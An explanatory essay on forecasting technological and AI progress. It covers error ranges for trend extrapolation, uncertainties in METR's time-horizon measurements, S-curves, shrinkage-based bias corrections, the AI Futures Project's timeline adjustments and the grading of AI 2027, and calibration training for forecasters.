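People usually extend a trend by plotting past values on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth forms a straight line, and continuing the line. This assumes that a value above or below the line will soon return to it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) instead uses a random walk with drift, which it found more accurate on average. Each year the logarithm of the quantity changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. If a price falls unusually far this year, next year's change starts from the lower price. The forecast starts from the logarithm of the latest value and adds the average past change once for each year ahead.

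The size of the likely error follows from the model:

variance of the log error ≈ s² × (T + T²/m)

Here T is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and s is the standard deviation of those changes, measured in logarithms. If s is 0.3, the quantity typically ends a year about a third above or a quarter below its expected value.

The s²T part comes from T years of future shocks, which are independent and each have variance s². The s²T²/m part comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. The average of m past changes has variance s²/m, and the forecast repeats any error in that average every year, so after T years the error is T times as large and its variance is T² times as large. The two parts are equal when T equals m. If a forecast looks further ahead than its data go back, uncertainty about the growth rate therefore adds more variance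 than future shocks do.

Suppose s is 0.3 and the forecaster has five past changes and looks five years ahead. The variance is 0.09 × (5 + 5) = 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.95. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, which is 1.56 in logarithms, or a factor of about 4.8. If the central forecast is 100, the range runs from 21 to 480.

Even this range is too narrow, because the forecaster has to estimate s from the same five changes and may have seen an unusually calm period. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails when data are scarce. This widens the range to a factor of 7.6 either way. With 16 past changes instead of five, it would be a factor of 3.8.

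### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polyester fibre and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead from the five latest yearly changes, without using any later data. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

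The errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks tend to continue, so a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another. A version of the model with correlated shocks fitted the errors well. In the example above, doubling the variance widens the range from a factor of 7.6 in either direction to a factor of about 17.

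The test found no significant bias for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to check. For a trend extended by ten years, this evidence supports widening the range without changing the central estimate. But Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole history, which nobody could have done at the time. They left out nuclear power, for example, whose costs rose. A forecaster who picks a technology because it has improved quickly so far can't exclude trends that will later stop.

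Faster technologies were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57% a year, and had an s of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for solar panels, whose price fell by about 10% a year. So a forecaster can't apply the s of a slow technology to AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, then on a log scale it is rising more than twice as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, and so faster than any technology in the test improved.

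A second method of extrapolation adds less reassurance than it seems to. Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number of units made so far, while the generalised form of Moore's law that Farmer and Lafond use relates cost to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods' errors and finds that they usually have the same sign and a similar size. If both methods give the same answer for 2030, both may well be wrong in the same direction.

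### METR's time horizon and the choice of start date

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs an AI system several times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, who often take several times longer than an AI system to finish them.

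In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The table shows what each implies over two years, starting from the 5.3 hours that METR then estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 13 times | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 250 hours |
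| 2024 | 89 days | 295 times | 1,600 hours |

The shortest horizon in the table is less than two working weeks and the longest is about nine months of full-time work. Horizons grew more slowly before 2024 than after, so a trend that includes the earlier years shows slower average growth. The doubling times differ by a factor of 2.2, but after two years of compounding, the horizons differ by a factor of more than 20.

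Forecasters can't choose the best start date from statistics alone. A late start is better if the growth rate has changed for good, but worse if the recent years were a lucky run. Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories gave more accurate forecasts, up to the 16 years they could test properly, which favours an early start. But their result depends on growth rates staying fairly stable, and AI's may not have been stable. Choosing the start date after looking at the chart is also risky, because someone who starts the line where it steepens will tend to overestimate growth.

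One solution is to average all three trends with equal weights. The central estimate is then growth by a factor of 57 over two years, and the trends differ by a standard deviation of 1.28 in natural logarithms. METR's estimate of the current horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two either way, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. Combining the two gives a standard deviation of 1.32, and a 90% range of roughly a factor of nine either way. Starting from 5.3 hours, the forecast after two years is about 300 hours, with a range from 34 hours to 2,700 hours, or from less than a working week to well over a working year. This range still leaves out future shocks. The three periods overlap, so the equal weights are only a convenience, but almost any reasonable weights would give a very wide range.

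Published ranges can be narrower than their own inputs justify. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. On this scale, the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The paper then converted the scale to time horizons and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). Under that conversion, however, each unit multiplies the horizon by about 40, so growth of 0.67 units a year instead of 0.55 would make the horizon 3.8 times longer after three years, or about 64 weeks. The upper limit of 30 weeks therefore looks too low, even before allowing for future shocks, and the upper limit matters more than the lower one to anyone preparing for dangerous capabilities.

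### Ceilings, scoring changes and broken series

The formula treats past values as exact, but past values for AI are inexact. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work writes in a note published by METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

The most serious problem is that AI systems are becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR (2026) explains in a later note that none of its roughly 230 tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the rest. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a forecaster recorded every system above that level at 16 hours, progress would appear to stop even if systems kept improving. The forecast should instead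 treat 16 hours as a lower limit for those systems.

Near the ceiling, the result also depends heavily on the statistical method. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. The model failed a few tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which flattened the fitted curve and extended it toward longer tasks. If it had passed them all, its measured horizon would have dropped to nine hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public would have reduced the 12-hour horizon to just over seven hours. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its method, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

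The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without a successful attempt fall within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, through the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

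These errors matter less for long-range forecasts than their size suggests, if they affect all models equally. If every horizon is 35% shorter than measured, the whole trend line shifts down and, at doubling times of 89 to 131 days, AI systems reach each level about two to three months later. An error that grows over time matters more because it changes the slope.

METR's trend in AI time horizons became steeper when it replaced part of its task suite in January 2026. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With lower values at the start and higher ones at the end, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth over two years from about 21 times to 48. The two trends used slightly different sets of models, but most of the change came from the new tasks and not from any new AI system.

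*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of public evidence up to August 2026, estimates how the two versions of the suite relate. For seven AI systems that METR measured on both, each doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Joining old results for early models to new results for later ones without converting them may therefore make a change of scale look like a change in the rate of progress. Seven systems are too few for a precise conversion, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

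The audit also found little data for testing possible causes of the trend. Many forecasts assume that capability depends on the computing power developers use to train a model. Of the 62 systems that Costa selected, only seven had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, and METR had measured none of the 35 systems whose weights anyone can download. METR also produced 52 of the audit's 71 main measurements, using one set of tasks and one method, so a flaw in either could affect all 52. Costa's sample does not include every system, and the paper is a preprint by a single author, but the gaps it counts are easy to check.

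Another change of scale is already under way. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

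An accurate forecast of METR's measure may therefore not predict useful work well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI systems can complete in real research at OpenAI are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. By his reading of OpenAI's data, the length of the tasks they completed with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend implied. These data cover only four months at one company, but if a forecaster wants to know when AI will automate research, the range has to account for the uncertain gap between test tasks and real ones, which may be growing.

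### Growth that bends

The formula also assumes that the average growth rate stays the same. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, in which growth starts exponentially, slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling and then stops. In the simplest version, called the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. The growth rate is 1% below its original value when the quantity is at 1% of the ceiling, and 50% below when it is at 50%.

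The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate. One grows exponentially without limit, and the other two have ceilings of 1,000 and 100. The unit of time is the exponential's doubling time.

| Doublings | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three doublings the curves are within 7% of each other, too close for any measurement of AI capabilities to separate them. After ten doublings, the exponential is 11 times as high as the lowest curve. An S-curve falls a factor of two below the exponential only when it reaches about half its own ceiling. A single measurement that is uncertain by a factor of two, as METR's often are, can't show the slowdown before then. A long series of measurements could show it sooner, but only if the scale stayed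 the same throughout.

METR rejects a logistic curve for time horizons because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling when the data cover only the left side of the curve. Both points are correct, but they support an exponential only as a description of past growth. The lack of a slowdown rules out a ceiling close to current levels but gives almost no information about one a hundred times higher.

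Growth can also come from stacked S-curves, in which a new method takes off as an old one reaches its limit. Computing, for example, kept getting cheaper as manufacturers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. The total can look exponential for decades even though each method levels off, but growth pauses if the next method arrives late. A forecaster who sees growth slow down can't tell from the chart whether it is near a final ceiling or will resume with a new method. To judge that, the forecaster needs evidence from outside the series about what researchers are working on.

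The ceiling may also come from the test rather than the technology. A percentage score has to level off near 100%, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Ho and colleagues deal with this by fitting an S-curve to each benchmark and placing all the benchmarks on their common scale. On that scale, the best models' capabilities had risen in a roughly straight line. This method provides a longer history than a single benchmark does, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. It is also least reliable for the hardest tests, on which few models have scored well.

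Growth can also speed up. METR spent nearly three months examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. For a capability that used to triple every year, that range would mean multiplying by between 4 and 27 every year. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

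A range based on one exponential is therefore too narrow even if the forecaster calculates it correctly. The forecaster can run the calculation for an exponential, for S-curves with a few different ceilings and for accelerating growth, then use judgement to give each some weight. Adding the alternatives widens the range most at long horizons, where the curves differ most.

### Solar power and the cost of caution

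The solar power projections of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, are a well-known example of forecasts that were too cautious. For years the agency projected much slower growth than occurred, even as new data came in. The IEA replies to critics that the projections were scenarios showing what would follow from particular policies, not forecasts.

That defence is fair for any one projection, because a scenario has not failed if governments adopt stronger policies than it assumes. It is weaker for the whole series, because when policies repeatedly turn out stronger than assumed, a forecaster should expect the pattern to continue. Many readers also used the scenarios as forecasts, and anyone who does this makes the same error, whatever the publisher intended.

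Simple extrapolation did badly as well. Farmer and Lafond pointed out that even the IEA's high-growth scenario for renewables had solar panels producing only 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, whereas the past trend implied that solar would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. Solar produced about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation for 2027 was far too high. Solar's share of electricity would only have to slightly more than double, however, to reach the IEA's figure for 2050.

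The trend in solar panel prices was a safer basis for a forecast than the trend in solar panel use. Farmer and Lafond note that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend, and they gave no error range for the 2027 figure. Their price model, based on 33 past yearly changes, implied a fall of about 82% between 2013 and 2030, with a 95% range of roughly a factor of eight above or below the predicted price and a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

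## Deciding how far to move a forecast

A forecaster's own past errors are the best guide to whether the next forecast is too high or too low. But most people who forecast AI have only one or two outcomes to learn from, so the correction should usually be much smaller than the past error. An analyst who forecast about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn might reasonably raise the next forecast by a sixth rather than double it.

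### The size of the correction

A full correction multiplies the next forecast by e raised to the average log error of past forecasts of the same kind. For Ruth, the invented analyst whose forecasts were all too high, this multiplier is 0.77.

But the average of a few errors includes luck as well as bias, and the luck won't repeat. Statisticians allow for this by shrinkage, which here means reducing the average error before applying it:

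corrected forecast = forecast × exp[n/(n + k) × mean log error]

The share of the full correction to apply is n/(n + k), where n is the number of past outcomes. The constant k is the variance of one forecaster's errors around that forecaster's own average, divided by the variance of average errors among comparable forecasters. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for a forecaster's individual errors and 0.29 for average errors across forecasters, k is 0.5²/0.29², or about 3. One past outcome then justifies a quarter of the full correction, three justify half, and nine justify three-quarters.

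Nobody seems to have collected enough AI forecasts to estimate k well, so 3 is only a working assumption. With five outcomes and a k of 3, Ruth would multiply her next forecast by 0.85 instead of 0.77. Her errors were very similar, between −0.18 and −0.41, so a smaller k and a larger correction would suit her better. But if all five companies sold into the same weak market, her errors may reflect one bad year, and n is closer to 1 than to 5. The number of forecasters doesn't affect n. The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents, but their forecasts of AI revenue had a single outcome, so n is 1.

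The formula shrinks the correction toward zero on the assumption that an unknown forecaster is as likely to be too low as too high. Anyone with good records for similar forecasters can instead shrink it toward those forecasters' average error. If the forecaster also pulls estimates toward a class mean, the past errors have to be measured on estimates that were adjusted in the same way. Otherwise, the correction for past errors will partly repeat that adjustment.

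### Two corrections in opposite directions

The survey's revenue forecast and OpenAI's outlook for the fourth quarter of 2026 need correcting in opposite directions. The survey figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the OpenAI figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) and NDTV Profit.

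| | Outside forecasters, end of 2025 | OpenAI's outlook, fourth quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast (annualized) | $16 billion | About $62 billion |
| Outcome | $30.4 billion | $50 billion at the end of November |
| Log error | +0.64 | −0.22 |
| Full correction | × 1.90 | × 0.81 |
| Correction with n = 1 and k = 3 | × 1.17 | × 0.95 |

The factor of 0.81 is provisional. If OpenAI's run rate reached $55 billion in December, the full correction would be 0.89. The factor applies only to OpenAI's internal outlook, not to outsiders' forecasts of its revenue.

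Averaging the two errors would be worse than ignoring both. Their mean is +0.21, so fully correcting for it would raise OpenAI's next outlook by 24%, even though the company's last one was too high. A correction for one subject also can't be applied to another. Even the small revenue correction, a factor of 1.17, would have raised the survey's 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified to an impossible 103%.

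Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in that survey, has published enough of her record to test the method on an individual forecaster. She forecast $17 billion for the same revenue question and recorded the outcome as $30.5 billion, a log error of +0.58. For December 2026, she forecast $110 billion. The full correction would raise that to $197 billion, and the shrunken correction would raise it to $127 billion.

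The December figures are not in, but the forecasts can be checked roughly. OpenAI's $50 billion and four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue add up to $118 billion, excluding xAI and any growth at Anthropic since September. If Anthropic reached $100 billion by the end of the year, the figure sources gave in Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), the two would total $150 billion. Cotra's own number would then be somewhat low, and the fully corrected one much too high.

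The survey's outdated starting figure accounts for 0.31 of Cotra's 0.58 error, and her new forecast starts from a current figure. Correcting for only the remaining 0.28 or so raises that forecast from $110 billion to $145 billion, or to $118 billion after shrinkage. However, Cotra describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, when it is 3.6 times $30.5 billion and a fivefold increase would be about $152 billion. This discrepancy needs to be resolved first because, if she meant fivefold, fixing it would change the forecast more than any correction that a single past error can justify.

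### Moving the median and widening the range

Forecasters often move the median and widen the range at once without noticing, which makes it hard to learn later which change helped.

Ivan, the invented analyst whose best guesses were right on average, had ranges that contained only one outcome in five. To find how much to widen them, he can take each past forecast and divide the distance from his best guess to the outcome by the distance from his best guess to the end of the range on that side, measuring both on a log scale. For company A, he guessed 8 with an upper limit of 9, and the outcome was 10, so the ratio is ln(10/8)/ln(9/8), or 1.9. His ranges would have had to be about 1.9 times as wide on that scale to contain four of the five outcomes, so he should widen his next range by that factor and keep his best guess the same.

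A forecaster who corrects the median also has to allow for error in the correction. If s is the standard deviation of the forecaster's individual log errors, the variance of the next log error is s² × (1 + 1/(n + k)). With s at 0.5, n at 1 and k at 3, the standard deviation is 0.56, and an 80% range extends by a factor of about 2 either way. For a corrected median of $127 billion, the range is $62 billion to $260 billion. An unlimited record of past forecasts would narrow it only to $67 billion to $241 billion, because most of the uncertainty comes from the next error rather than from doubt about the bias.

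In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, widened his model's forecast for advanced AI without moving the median. His intuition and some private information suggested earlier dates than the model's, while caution and a likely slowdown in one kind of training suggested later ones. He moved probability to both ends, giving a 9% chance of events "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that general AI would not exist in 2050.

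His colleague Brendan Halstead made a more ambiguous change in mid-2026 to a forecast of when an "automated coder" would arrive. The term means AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these probabilities were overconfident and cut them to 60% and 80%.

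Both dates are later than the model's median, so widening the range or moving the median later would lower the probability of arrival by either date. Only the chance of an early arrival would show which change was made, because widening the range raises it and a later median lowers it. If the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in logarithms) starting in summer 2026, Halstead's cuts imply a median about six months later and a spread almost 30% wider. These two effects cancel within the first year, so the chance of arrival in that time hardly changes. Halstead therefore probably doesn't consider an early arrival much less likely than the model does.

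### Adjustments at the AI Futures Project

A conservative adjustment deliberately shifts a forecast in the direction where an error would do less harm. It differs from a bias correction, which is meant only to improve accuracy, but forecasters seldom separate the two. Staff of the AI Futures Project publish both their model's output and the personal forecasts they reach after adjusting it, so outsiders can examine the adjustments.

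The best-documented adjustment concerns the "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's model gave December 2028, but Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027*, put his median at 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives his reasons: the model might be flawed or leave something out, and other ways of estimating the date mostly pointed later. In mid-2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment and that 2030 now looked more accurate.

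The project's later review of one version of the model supports Lifland's view in April 2025 that undiscovered problems would mostly delay the predicted date. With median inputs, that version had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its replacement predicted December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up its own development before it could fully automate coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research, and it also contained a bug. New estimates of the inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year.

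This is still not a successful forecast, because no superhuman coder has arrived. Lifland is comparing an old forecast with his current beliefs, which keep changing. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Errors in the model had suggested later dates, but both medians moved earlier, mainly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of new coding models.

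Lifland adjusts the model's dates in both directions. In January 2026 he put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's forecast, but put AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the second stage too slow because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. For each adjustment he names a missing factor and the direction of its effect, which makes the adjustment much easier to check than a general allowance for caution.

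#### Caution inside the inputs

Forecasters make some adjustments before the model produces a date. One of the project's methods extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that an automated coder would plausibly bring in. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used a current growth rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At that rate, a twentyfold increase in revenue takes 18 to 22 months instead of 16.

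So far the lower rate looks justified, and may even be too high. Anthropic's third-quarter growth was equivalent to 4.6 times a year. Going from $65 billion at the end of July to the $100 billion that Reuters' sources expected by the end of December would be equivalent to only 2.8 times a year. The project made its cut out of general caution, but also because some of the revenue growth had come from AI companies devoting more of their computing power to customers and earning better margins on it, neither of which can continue for ever.

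The project's preferred method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a present uplift of 4 and, after an adjustment for one unusually strong model, a doubling time of 3.5 months. With those inputs, uplift reaches 20 in nine months.

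Kokotajlo had good reason to doubt the survey, since employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and colleagues he respects believe the doubling time is longer. But his inputs already add a year for such doubts, so delaying the resulting date again because AI companies exaggerate would count the same doubt twice.

### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* predicts a detailed course of events with dates, so its authors could grade its speed as well as its individual numbers. They checked whether the world was roughly following that course, then estimated how fast. If the scenario has something happen after six months and it actually takes eight, the world is moving at 75% of the predicted pace.

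In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%. The result depended heavily on how the graders averaged. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, but over individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The graders preferred the category averages because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Their mid-2026 grading gave 70% to 90%, but they had dropped the oldest predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change in method.

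One low score shows how a mistake about the starting point can look like slow progress. The graders gave AI's speed-up of software research a pace of only 17%. One of them explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the speed-up's level, not its growth rate. They had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and by late 2025 it had only reached that earlier estimate. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, one of the authors conceded that the grade was arguably too harsh.

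To turn a pace into a date, the project divides the time the scenario allows by the pace:

new date = start + (scenario date − start)/pace

The scenario starts in April 2025, and the project's calculation puts its automated coder at the beginning of 2027, 21 months later.

| Pace | Months after April 2025 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
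| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |

The formula assumes that the past pace will continue, but the pace could change. By August 2026, 16 months had passed. At a pace of 75%, the world had covered 12 of the scenario's months and had nine to go. If the pace stayed at 75%, those nine would take another 12 months, and the automated coder would arrive in August 2027. If it rose to 100%, they would take nine months, and the coder would arrive in May 2027. Shrinkage should therefore apply only to the pace of the remaining months, since the delay so far has already happened.

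A constant pace is also unlikely over longer periods. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) during 2027. At 65% of that speed, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and adjusting for that slowdown moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

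The new dates also correct the scenario, not its authors' forecasts. The scenario described a course of events they considered especially likely, but their median forecasts were later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Applying the 75% pace to Lifland's forecast of a superhuman coder in 2030 would push it to about 2032, although he had already allowed for the scenario being too fast.

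Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that the pace method roughly agrees with the project's three other methods, which are based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. In mid-2026 this made him slightly more confident, and he moved his median one month earlier. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to those three methods for his own forecast, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously inclined to confirm their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift method before choosing his uplift inputs.

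### Corrections that make forecasts worse

Organisations where several people review a forecast often mark it down more than once. If an analyst, a finance director and an investment committee each applied the full correction of 0.81 to OpenAI's outlook of $62 billion, the result would be $33 billion, which is further from the actual $50 billion than the original was. Each reviewer would believe that the forecast had been cut by a fifth, when the total cut was almost half. A sign of this problem is that final forecasts regularly turn out too low when the first drafts were closer. To prevent it, reviewers should keep the original number with the forecast, along with a list of every change and the reason for it.

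Corrections also become outdated. In 2021 Lifland's median forecast for general AI was 2060, partly because he discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety, whom he considered biased toward early dates or selected for expecting them. The argument was reasonable, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. By July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, and his median was 2050. It was 2038 by January 2024 and 2031 by April 2025, then moved later to 2035 during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Nobody yet knows which date is right, but a fixed correction in either direction would at some point have conflicted with his own later views.

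Cotra's errors changed direction too. She felt that in earlier years she had underestimated benchmark performance and overestimated AI's practical usefulness, though she hadn't recorded those predictions. Her 2025 forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. Correcting for her earlier tendencies would have made all those errors larger.

A forecaster can tell whether a correction is out of date by scoring both the original and the corrected forecasts. If the corrected forecasts keep missing in the opposite direction to the original bias, and the originals do better, the forecaster should drop the correction. A short run of misses is weak evidence, because even an unbiased forecaster has a one in four chance of making three errors in a row in the same direction, and a one in 16 chance of making five. Past errors also become less informative when the method or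 the question changes. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecast dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Its earlier dates had been unclear on this point, so their errors are a poor guide to the errors in the new ones.

When forecasters inflate their forecasts because they expect a cut, the inflation is harder to detect because it makes the cut look justified. Suppose a sales manager makes unbiased forecasts, and a new finance director multiplies them by 0.8. The manager soon learns to submit $125 million when expecting $100 million. The next reviewer finds that outcomes are 80% of submitted forecasts and concludes that the cut was right. Reviewers can detect the inflation by checking its timing, because the submitted forecasts became too high only after the cuts began, and a correction based on earlier years would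 have been zero.

A forecaster who moves a date later to allow for overlooked factors needs a reason to think that those factors would mostly cause delay. The planning fallacy gives some reason to expect this in a complicated project, and the AI Futures Project's review found that its model's faults had mostly made the dates too early. But the missing factors that Halstead listed in mid-2026 were mixed. Early results suggested that AI already matched human experts in choosing research directions, at least on some tasks, and he expected more spending on data centres than the model assumed. Both would make the automated coder arrive earlier, while poor judgement or unreliable behaviour in AI systems might delay it. He then added "unknown unknowns", which he assumed would move the median later. If the known omissions point both ways, a forecaster who has no reason to think the unknown ones are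 different should widen the range on both sides.

Writing down in advance what would count as evidence makes one-sided adjustments harder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect advanced AI sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it grew twofold or less. By the end of September, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate had already grown about fourfold.

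## Training and paying forecasters to be accurate

Correcting a finished forecast requires a record of the forecaster's past errors. Training and rewards might produce better forecasts from the start. Less than an hour of training improved volunteers' scores on short-range political questions by 6% to 12%. Much briefer exercises did not improve small firms' sales forecasts. Large prizes removed most of the owners' average optimism but did not make their forecasts much more accurate. There is hardly any evidence on whether training or rewards improve forecasts made five or more years ahead.

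### A calibration exercise

Carol, the invented analyst whose 90% forecasts came true only 60% of the time, could practise on general-knowledge questions, because she can check her answers immediately. Each question, such as whether Lima or Bogotá is further south, has two possible answers. She picks one and says how sure she is, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. After 200 questions, she groups her answers by confidence and counts how many in each group were right. Her results might look like this.

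| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 100% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Carol was right 62% of the time, but her average confidence was 72%. She should say 65% when she feels 80% sure, an adjustment that *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also uses as its example. If she replaced each stated confidence with the share of answers she got right at that level, her Brier score would improve from 0.245 to 0.228, about 7%, although she would know no more about geography. She needs many questions to estimate those shares, because with 40 answers at a level, luck alone typically moves the share by seven or eight percentage points.

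*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this kind of practice in two experiments. The researchers trained 24 people on tests of 200 questions and gave each person feedback after every test. Some took 11 tests and others took three. People learned a good deal, but nearly all of the learning followed the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Someone who becomes well calibrated on geography may therefore still be overconfident about AI.

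The kind of feedback matters too. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and found that showing them how their stated probabilities compared with what happened improved their calibration. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback on people's performance with information about the subject they were judging. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence, while information about the subject made people better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones but also more overconfident. A briefing on the latest AI models may have both effects on an analyst who does not also see her own forecasting record.

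#### Asking for the two ends of a range separately

Asking forecasters for each end of a range separately can improve their ranges without any training. Forecasters normally give both ends of an 80% range together, and such ranges contain the true value only 30% to 40% of the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles in separate steps, which raised that share to nearly 60%, according to *Overconfident Pessimism*. The resulting ranges were wider and better centred. A person asked only for the low end has to think of reasons why the value might be low, and then has to find different reasons for the high end.

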